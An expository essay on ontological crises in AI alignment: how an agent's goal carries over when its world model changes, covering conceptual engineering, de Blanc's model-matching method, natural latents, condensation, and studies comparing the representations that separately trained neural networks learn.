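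How a goal should be translated depends largely on whose purpose counts. Suppose a government tells an agent to protect all the fish in a bay, at a time when everyone counts whales as fish. If the agent then adopts the biologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales, it will stop protecting them. The biologists had good reasons for their choice, but these were not reasons to stop protecting whales.

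P. F. Strawson made a related objection in 1963. He compared giving a scientific replacement to philosophers who want to understand an ordinary concept with giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. He wrote that this changes the subject instead of solving their problem.

Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. We may wonder whether the plate is really warm, since neither of them seems mistaken. If we ask about its temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because we can use a thermometer. But the thermometer doesn't explain why neither seemed mistaken about the warmth. An agent whose goal is to keep Jessica and Luke warm could fail them in much the same way, by holding the room at its target temperature while Luke shivered.

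Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred jobs but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine made for the purpose, and nobody complains that this evades the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Pinder quotes Patrick Maher's answer that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson's philosophers, however, wanted to understand ordinary language itself.

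Many practical goals, such as keeping milk fresh, are like the bacteriologist's. Goals about comfort or fairness are more like the philosopher's problem, because what people care about may depend on all the ways they ordinarily use the words "comfort" and "fairness".

Pinder points out that the charge of changing the subject applies only if the new concept replaces the old one. A physicist can use temperature at work and still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. An agent could likewise plan in terms of temperature while its goal remained about warmth. It would then need to know how temperature relates to warmth, and people's judgments are evidence about that.

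Jonah Schupbach used such judgments to test a formula for how well a hypothesis explains some evidence. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns, without knowing which, and rated how well each urn would explain the draws. On average, Schupbach's formula came closer to their ratings than rival formulas did. Programmers could compare several definitions of "warm" with people's judgments in the same way, but only for situations that people can judge.

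### Replies from conceptual engineering

Philosophers now call the work of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering", and many of them have tried to answer Strawson. Some argue that revising a concept needn't change the subject. Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist's Rubric*, holds that the objection fails whenever the old concept survives the revision. Valtonen (2026), in *Conceptual Engineering*, argues that a concept's identity depends on its origin, not its content, so it can change its meaning and remain the same concept.

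This may be a good answer to Strawson, but it does little to protect a goal. An agent meant to keep a building warm could revise its concept of warmth little by little until it applied to electricity. By Valtonen's standard the agent could still have the same concept, even though everyone in the building would be cold.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, argue that what counts as staying on the same topic should depend on what the people in the conversation care about. They discuss Peter Railton's proposal to redefine what is good for a person as, roughly, what a perfectly rational and almost all-knowing version of that person would want for them. If people could use the new definition without misunderstandings but no longer let the word "good" guide their decisions, the topic would have changed for anyone who wanted guidance, though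 not for anyone who mainly wanted smooth communication.

For a goal, guidance is what matters. Valtonen recounts Delia Belleri's example of two definitions of torture. The United Nations definition covers severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. A definition from the US Department of Justice requires pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. People using the two definitions would agree about the worst cases and could easily think they were discussing the same thing. But an agent with the goal of preventing torture would ignore a great deal of cruelty if it adopted the second definition.

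If the participants' interests determine what counts as the same topic, then bad interests can help determine it too. McPherson and Plunkett accept this because staying on topic is only one of several considerations, and a definition that encourages racism is objectionable whether or not it keeps the topic. The problem is more serious for an agent that translates its own goal, because it could find that the easiest translation to satisfy also preserves everything it cares about. The interests that count should therefore be those of the people who gave it the goal.

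Others accept that the topic changes. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (Knoll 2020) proposes that conceptual engineering should mainly aim to change topics for the better. An agent that followed this advice would admit that it was adopting a new goal, and would have to show that the new goal was an improvement. It could no longer justify its actions by saying that it was following instructions.

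Belleri (2021) points out that in some inquiries people aim to preserve the meanings of their terms, while in others they are open to revising them from the start, which limits the scope of Strawson's objection. Programmers could similarly specify in advance which parts of a goal an agent may revise.

Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Herman Cappelen defends conceptual engineering by pointing out that people often count as talking about the same thing even when they use a word with slightly different meanings. In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) thinks this answers the everyday version of Strawson's objection but not the more theoretical one. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises the deeper worry that a revised concept may keep the subject but leave the original problem unsolved. Luke's thermostat has this fault because it is about warmth in some reasonable sense but leaves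 Luke cold.

### Agents with other meta-preferences

Smoothness doesn't depend on arbitrary labels, so a principled translation could be based on it. But an agent with the same original goal and the same evidence might care more about simplicity. It would then keep the staircase, and no fact about the line of positions would show that it had made a mistake.

The choice can still be made for reasons. Suppose a woman leaves "my boat" to her niece in her will, then trades the boat for two smaller ones, a racing dinghy and a more valuable antique. Her executor reads her letters to find out whether she wanted the niece to go sailing or to have something worth money. Another woman might have written the same will for the opposite reason, and her executor should then choose the other boat. Both executors have principled reasons, although each reason applies only to the will of the woman who held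 it. An executor who handed over whichever boat was easier to transport would not have a principled reason.

A translation can be principled in the same sense if it follows the meta-preferences of whoever the goal belongs to. It won't convince agents with different meta-preferences, but a translation can be principled without convincing everyone.

The problem is bigger if the letters contain no guidance. Hardly anyone has a view about whether their preferences over quantum states should have small steps or few bends. If designers pick one anyway, they are making a new decision about what to value, even if they describe it as carrying out an old one. The decision may still be sensible, and for many goals it will make little difference. But the old goal doesn't support it over the alternatives, just as a speaker's behaviour doesn't support one of Quine's translation manuals over another.

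Meta-preferences can also go out of date. Smoothness assumes a list of states and of actions that lead from one to another, and a later model may have different ones. The agent would then have to translate its meta-preferences too, and might need further preferences about how to do that. This regress is harmless if the remaining candidate translations all recommend the same actions, or if people don't mind which one the agent adopts. Fewer such decisions would also be needed if, as de Blanc hoped, the structure of the two models could rule out most of the candidates first.

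## Whether the structure of two models fixes a mapping between them

An agent needs meta-preferences only where the structure of its two models doesn't determine the mapping φ between them. If structure always determined φ, translating a goal would be a calculation, and agents that cared about different things would get the same mapping. De Blanc proposed such a calculation, which gives sensible results in a simple corridor, but an even simpler case shows that structure alone can't always determine φ.

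### Letting each model simulate the other

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The old and new models can have different states, but they share actions and sensors.

A good translation should let the agent use either model in place of the other. To predict what an action will do in a state of the new ontology, the agent could translate that state into the old ontology with φ, let the old model predict the result, and translate the result back. The last step needs a second mapping, ψ, from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it is usually only an approximate inverse. The translated prediction should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold with the two models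 exchanged.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cost of using a distribution Q when the true distribution is P:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log_2\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and infinite if Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. Treating a fair coin as one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives a divergence of 0.74 bits per toss. Treating the biased coin as fair gives 0.53 bits, so the order of P and Q matters.

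Let the matrix $T_0^x$ hold the old model's probabilities for the next state after action x, and let $A_0$ hold its probabilities for each sensor reading. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ do the same for the new model. Each matrix has one column per state, and the divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. De Blanc looks for the φ and ψ that minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

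(The published formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. De Blanc's explanation in words, that $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\psi$ close to $A_0$, leads to the terms above.)

### From four squares to five

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. No mapping can score perfectly, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. De Blanc's program started from random mappings and gradually improved them. The best result from ten runs was:

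| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to. De Blanc mentions a somewhat implausible alternative, that perhaps the agent should stop one square short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. But a mapping that paired the new fourth square with the old right end would predict the reading "right end" where the agent sees neither end, and the sensor terms give that error an infinite penalty.

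The result is more debatable for an agent that wanted to stand on the third square. In the old corridor, that square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No square in the new corridor is both. The mapping gives the full value to the fourth square, next to the right end, and about half to the middle one. The fourth square gets more because one step right from it reaches the right end, as it did from the old third square. But someone who chose the third square for its distance from the left end would want the agent on the middle square.

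Translation also loses information. An agent that translates the new middle square into the old ontology and back has a 28 per cent chance of recovering it and a 36 per cent chance of getting each of its neighbours instead. The agent recovers the two end squares almost perfectly. Goals about the ends are therefore much safer to translate than goals about the middle, and the agent can calculate this before it acts.

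De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large ontologies. A model with just 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, so φ would have about a trillion entries. The method also assumes the agent's sensors and the length of its time steps stay the same.

### Two rooms that look alike

Even with unlimited computing power, the criterion can fail completely. Suppose a robot's only actions are to stay where it is and to switch between two rooms that look exactly alike. Its old model labels the rooms A and B, and its new model labels them 1 and 2. The models are otherwise identical. The robot's goal is to be in room A, because it has to guard a safe there.

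| Mapping | Score (0 is perfect) | Value of room 1 | Value of room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is A, 2 is B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 is B, 2 is A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each new room is half A, half B | 8 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B scores perfectly, as expected. But the swapped pairing, which gives the robot the opposite goal, also scores perfectly, because staying and switching work the same way from either room and the sensors read the same in both.

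De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models and to match them exactly if their structures are identical. No scoring rule can do both here. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the new model unchanged, so a rule that ignores labels has to treat the two new rooms alike. The only mapping that treats the two rooms in each pair alike is the half-and-half one, which doesn't match the models exactly and leaves the robot indifferent about where it goes.

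This is a small-scale case of Quine's indeterminacy, but its consequences are worse than those of swapping London for Everest. Here φ swaps whole states and nothing compensates for the swap, so the robot may guard an empty room.

Additional information can distinguish the correct mapping from the swapped one. If the robot has a log of its actions, both models can describe "the room where the robot was first switched on", since the robot is in that room whenever it has changed rooms an even number of times. De Blanc's models have no starting state, so the criterion can't use this. A difference between the rooms would also help. If a microphone picks up a hum 90 per cent of the time in one room and 50 per cent of the time in the other, and both models include this, the swapped mapping has a penalty of about 2.5 bits and the correct one still has none.

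But a difference between the rooms can also favor the wrong mapping. Suppose the old model wrongly placed the hum in the room with the safe, and the new model correctly places it in the other room. The criterion then gives a perfect score to the mapping that pairs the room that hums in the old model with the room that hums in the new one, and the robot leaves the safe unguarded. Structural matching works to the extent that the old model accurately represented the features that distinguish its states.

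### Concepts that any rival model must contain

Most goals don't require a match between whole models. An agent that wants a warm room needs a counterpart only for warmth. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which individual concepts are certain to have a counterpart in another model, partly to explain why translation works so well in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out its possible meanings before they heard it.

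Suppose the old and new models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of thermometers at opposite ends of a room. Each model explains the connection between the readings with a latent, a hidden variable that the agent infers but does not observe. The old model's latent is Λ and the new model's is M. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

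1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

2. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the frame shows it.

If M also mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Λ must be a function of M. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. So each value of M determines exactly one value of Λ.

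The function maps the new latent to the old one, which is the direction an agent needs for φ. An agent that has both models can also compute it with the earlier method, in which the models exchange only sensor readings. The agent takes a value of M, uses the new model to predict a reading, and applies f₁ to that reading. In general this method gives a probability distribution over old states, but for a natural latent it gives a single answer.

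Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other mediating latent has this guarantee. The new model might use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Λ is a function of that latent only if X₁ alone determines Λ. The new model might instead use X₂, so X₂ alone must also determine Λ. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If the old and new latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information and differ only in their labels. Quine's rival translators would then have no substantive disagreement, at least for that concept and those observations.

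### Temperature and a biased coin

Temperature is a standard example of an approximate natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk is enough to estimate the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about the state of a distant one.

This helps de Blanc's temperature agent, but it has to choose X₁ and X₂ carefully. It can use thermometer readings from two places, but not the positions and speeds of atoms, because its classical and quantum models describe those differently. If the quantum model explains why the thermometer readings agree, it must contain something that determines the old temperature, even if it has no variable called temperature.

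Real concepts meet the two conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, both in bits. The uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows M is then at most

$$H(\Lambda \mid M) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a shorter proof of the theorem that uses only the algebra of information.

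In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the majority, meaning whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is zero. The first batch's majority is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same one. The majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

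So a goal about the winning side would carry over to a model that contains only the bias. The winning side isn't a natural latent, because Carol can know that heads won without knowing by how much, so the two counts remain correlated. But the proof requires only that the old concept be redundant and that the new latent mediate. A comment on the online version of *Natural latents* applies the same conditions to people and an AI: if the AI's latent mediates and the human concept is redundant, people can in principle estimate what they care about from the AI's latent, without making the observations themselves.

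However, 0.12 bits is an average. It would be the same whether the translation were about 98 per cent certain in every case, or perfect in 88 per cent of cases and no better than a coin toss in the rest. In the second situation, an optimizer could spend all its time in the cases where the translation is unreliable.

### When the models disagree

The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. An agent in an ontological crisis has just found a model that predicts something better, so the assumption fails somewhere, but it only has to hold for the observations that matter to the concept. For example, a balance and a low-speed collision both reveal an object's mass, and Newton's and Einstein's theories make practically the same predictions about both. Relativity must therefore contain something that determines Newtonian mass at low speeds, and rest mass and relativistic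 mass both do. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the two theories predict different results for collisions. The theorem no longer applies there, and that is also where the agent has to choose between the two kinds of mass.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample showing that near-agreement between two models' predictions does not guarantee a mapping between their natural latents. A million random bits go into a channel and a million bits come out. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about one in a quadrillion, or 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second's is empty. Both latents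 meet the two conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

One commenter replied that concepts ought to change this easily. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could lead neuroscientists to reorganize their whole picture of the brain. That seems right about concepts, but it isn't reassuring about goals. Fifty bits is very little evidence, yet it would leave an agent that wanted to preserve the message with a new model that didn't contain one.

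The same post partly repairs this problem by showing how to construct latents for the two agents that still differ in content but agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The construction also gives a general bound, which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a latent stays natural in a weighted average of several models' predictions, whatever the weights, then it is approximately natural in each model. The post gives the example of a set of stock-market models, one of which outputs random prices. Giving that model more weight would spoil a latent such as "market conditions". An agent unsure which of several theories was true could use this test to check the concepts in its goal before committing to any of them. The test would only protect it against theories it had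 already thought of.

The choice of observations can decide hard cases without anyone noticing, because the observations may be chosen without those cases in mind. Suppose an agent recognizes diamonds by their hardness and how much they bend light. A diamond made of carbon-14 passes both tests, so the translated goal would include it. If the agent had used density, it would have found the same stone about a sixth denser than its old model predicted, and the theorem would not have covered such stones.

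### The price of noise

Exact natural latents almost never exist. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) illustrates this with a random bit and a copy of it. If the copy is perfect, the bit is a natural latent. If the copy is instead replaced with a fresh random bit 1 per cent of the time, it still carries 0.955 bits of information about the original, but two observers who each see one of the bits can no longer write down anything about their bits that is guaranteed to match.

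Approximate natural latents have a minimum error as well, which *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out. Let R₁ be what X₂ still adds about the latent for someone who has already seen X₁, and let R₂ be the reverse. Write I for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For any latent and any probabilities,

$$R_1 + R_2 = \big[I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2)\big] + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

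The last term is the connection between X₁ and X₂ that the latent does not explain. The bracket is the information in the latent beyond what X₁ and X₂ share. A latent can make the last term zero, but it may need extra information to do so. If a copied bit is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the original and the copy share 0.531 bits of information, while the simplest latent that fully explains their connection contains 0.873. An observer who sees only the original or only the copy can't fully recover the extra 0.342 bits.

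More data does not always remove this gap. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip the same biased coin many times. Adding Bob's flips to Alice's would double her sample and halve the variance of her estimate, giving her half a bit more information about the bias. The same is true for Bob, so however many flips they make, each alone knows half a bit less than they would together. The post concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept will differ slightly from ours.

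For most goals this should matter very little. With 1,000 flips, Alice's estimate of a nearly fair coin is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, and adding Bob's 1,000 flips would reduce that to 1.1. A goal that tolerates an error of a few points is unaffected. A coarser concept, such as which side the coin favours, is more robust still, because the range around one half where the answer is in doubt shrinks as flips accumulate. The exact formulas for these errors also assume that the observations follow bell curves, which the series' *Introduction* admits is not even approximately true of the real world.

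Some latents are noisy, meaning that even complete observations don't fully determine their values, and the guarantees for these are much less satisfying. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a deterministic latent could always replace an approximate noisy one. They report in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw, so the question is still open.

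### Existing and being found

A mapping can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. For example, a new model might store the temperature in encrypted form. Its latent would still mediate, so the old temperature would be a function of it, but someone who looked only at the stored numbers would have to break the encryption to recover that function. An agent that can run the model has an easier task, because the model has to decrypt the temperature to predict a thermometer reading. The agent still has to know which variable to vary and which readings to look at. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it would be hard for agents to figure out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

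*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that comparing sufficiently diverse classes of data can identify hidden concepts, without assumptions about what type of concepts they are. When the classes aren't diverse enough overall, local comparisons can still identify some of the concepts. Similarly, in the two-room example, more observations of the same kind would never distinguish the rooms, but observations under different conditions might, for instance if only one room floods when it rains.

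### Models with many concepts

The theorem deals with one latent at a time, but a real world model has thousands, which cover overlapping parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) extends the idea to whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* with the analogy of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

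Copying the same material into several notebooks is wasteful, because a visitor with several questions would make the clerk fetch it more than once. Questions about fluids and about animal populations both involve differential equations, so the equations should have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. Putting everything in one big notebook is also wasteful, because the clerk has to fetch all of it for every question. The best arrangement puts each piece of shared information in one place. The notebooks represent concepts.

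A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions requires fetching no more information than the answers contain. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that two perfect condensations of the same material must correspond, in that each concept in one is a function of its counterpart in the other and the more general concepts above that counterpart. The agreement between natural latents is the special case in which one concept covers everything. The general guarantee is weaker because the function may also need the more general concepts.

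The correspondence can be looser still. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by one at every step. One person might organize a record of the walk by noting its value at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another might divide the record at slightly different places. No value in one person's list then matches a single value in the other's, but a few values from one list are enough to estimate each value in the other fairly well.

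A few-to-one correspondence may be enough to translate a goal. φ can take any number of new variables, provided that together they determine the old one. Condensation explicitly allows new concepts that the old vocabulary can't define, but these are no obstacle either, because φ maps new states to old ones.

Condensation shares some limits with the simpler theorem. Demski notes that a perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. *Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories also start from a few variables the two agents already share. A single agent can use its stored sensor readings as these variables, but two agents with different bodies and senses would first have to agree on what they were both observing.

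### Goals that leave too few traces

The redundancy condition favours things that leave the same evidence in many places, such as the temperature of a room, the colour of a bicycle, and many other everyday things. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* therefore treats the conditions as a way to connect the inside of a neural network's model with the inside of a person's, in at least some cases, without assuming that the two are built alike.

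But the comment on *Natural latents* that describes how people could read their concepts off an AI's latent also notes that a difficulty remains, because people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. Suppose a museum wants to keep an original painting, and a forger has made a copy that no instrument can tell from it. As with the two rooms, a new model could swap the two canvases without making any of its predictions worse. The museum could rely on a record of where each canvas has been, if it has one.

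The theorem doesn't apply to facts that leave evidence in only one part of the world. For example, a prisoner may have told only one friend that he is innocent, or a patient may hide her pain from everyone but her doctor. A new model might still represent the prisoner's innocence or the patient's pain, but it isn't certain to, because an agent that dropped either from its model could still predict nearly everything it observed.

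## Whether separately trained AI systems arrive at matching concepts

Natural latents are concepts that any sufficiently accurate model must contain in some form, but the theorem about them doesn't establish which concepts a neural network will learn. Researchers can investigate that by comparing separately trained networks. If these usually learn the same concepts, an agent that replaces its model has a good chance of finding its old concepts in the new one. In the networks compared so far, concepts match fairly well for broad categories and much less well in detail.

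### One model of reality

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a single model of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether that data is pictures, text or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Landau and Keren recount that the four researchers connected their hypothesis with convergent realism. Kuhn rejected this view, which holds that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world.

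A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar embeddings. The numbers themselves can't be compared across networks, since the seventh number in one has nothing to do with the seventh in another. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest embeddings in a vision model, and the ten captions closest to its own caption in a language model. The score for picture i is the share of neighbours that match:

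$$s_i = \frac{|N^A(i) \cap N^B(i)|}{10}.$$

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. More capable language models tended to score higher, and this trend was the main evidence for the hypothesis.

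### Similarity that comes from size

Other measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these global measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of entries in each embedding. With 1,024 examples and thousands of entries per example, some patterns will match by accident, and this spurious similarity grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of examples. Depth is another cause, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and the best of 900 accidental matches will look better than the best of 100. Width hardly affects the neighbour score, because the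 number of neighbours that match by chance depends only on how many neighbours and examples there are.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and then searched for the best-matching layers again. They repeated this many times to find the score c that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceeded. The calibrated score is

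$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - c}{1 - c}\right).$$

If the raw score is 0.5 and c is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, a language model's capability correlated at 0.86 with its global similarity to vision models, measured by the standard metric linear CKA. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on one overall geometry. The language models in this test date from 2023 or earlier, so they are far weaker than current ones.

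### Which things are alike, and how much

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the measures that lost their trend are global and use exact distances. Either difference could explain the result.

You and colleagues therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all 1,024 points with the shortest possible set of 1,023 links, like the shortest road system that connects every town. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common. Larger models again tended to score higher after calibration, and across the same 204 pairs this score had a correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score, so the agreement isn't only local.

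They then made distances count. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter. They weighted shared neighbours in the same way.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10 per cent | Neighbour score that remains | Link score that remains |
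|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 per cent | 83.0 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 per cent | 34.9 per cent |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

A stricter rule has to give lower scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. As networks improve, their representations seem to converge on which things are alike, but much less on how alike they are.

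This difference can matter to a goal because a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and doesn't just rank them. Suppose a medical AI's goal is to keep its patient as close to healthy as possible, as measured by its own model. In the old model, flu is 1 unit from healthy and pneumonia is 4. The AI would accept a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia to avoid certain flu, since the expected distance is 0.8. If the new model keeps flu at 1 unit but puts pneumonia at 6, it still ranks pneumonia as worse than flu, but the expected distance rises to 1.2 and the AI will choose the flu.

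### A larger crowd of neighbours

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, even the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test with a pool of 15 million, and the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the pool grew in the same way. When they instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the pool as neighbours, the agreement between pictures and text stayed about the same at every size.

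Some researchers argue that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. An agent that aims to collect more cars like this one would collect different cars if it switched from one model to the other.

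Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions had left out too much by using photographs with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved with longer descriptions, but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so "shared categories, different details" is probably too simple.

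Better language models may not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they ranked the models by their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, the recent ones no longer followed the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. The trend partly continued on the older benchmarks that Huh and colleagues used.

This disagreement doesn't look much like weak incommensurability, because it seems to run through many subjects at once. It also isn't the kind of translation failure that matters for a goal. A vision model that groups cars by pose may still record their make, and a mapping φ could extract it. Neighbour scores measure which differences are large in a network's representations, but those representations may also contain many small differences. A low score is therefore weak evidence that no good φ exists.

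Koepke and colleagues think we should expect broad agreement, and therefore high scores, from models that learned from overlapping internet data. People chose what to photograph and what to write about it, so the networks may be converging on human categories rather than on the structure of reality. That would be reassuring for goals stated in human terms, as long as later models also learn from human material, but less reassuring about an AI that got its concepts from its own experiments.

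### Translating without a dictionary

Building a translator is a more direct way to test whether two networks' concepts can be translated. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text-embedding models, which search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. They trained each translator on one model's embeddings of a million short passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. Unlike Quine's linguist, who could see the rabbit that speakers were responding to, the translator received only the embeddings and none of the text.

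Jha and colleagues trained the translator to meet several requirements. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original, and passages should be about as similar to one another after translation as before. In one test case, the translator chose the right passage 91 per cent of the time when trained with all the requirements, and almost never when any one of the main requirements was removed.

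To test a translator, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 embeddings from the other model belonged to the same passage. Across 20 combinations of five models, the closest embedding was the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Without translation, the rate was close to zero for models built on different base networks. The translators had learned only from questions and answers based on Wikipedia, so Jha and colleagues also tested them on tweets (with 800 candidates instead of 8,192) and medical records.

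| Translation between models | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Granite to GTR | 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Granite to GTE | 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 8 per cent |
| GTR to E5 | 84 per cent | 53 per cent | 1 per cent |

Stella and GTE share a base network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even before translation. For the other pairs, the medical records show the same danger as the two kinds of mass, which is that a translation can work very well on familiar material and then fail on unfamiliar material. A translation's score on Wikipedia does little to predict such a failure. Translating from Granite to GTE worked better on Wikipedia than translating from GTR to E5, but both translations were nearly useless for finding the right medical record.

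The translation can also be simple. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) sorted each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters, matched the clusters by how similar they were to one another, and looked for the rotation that best mapped one set onto the other. After refinement, the method found the right passage at least 96 per cent of the time for all 20 combinations. It needed 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while the earlier method took one to seven days on a graphics chip.

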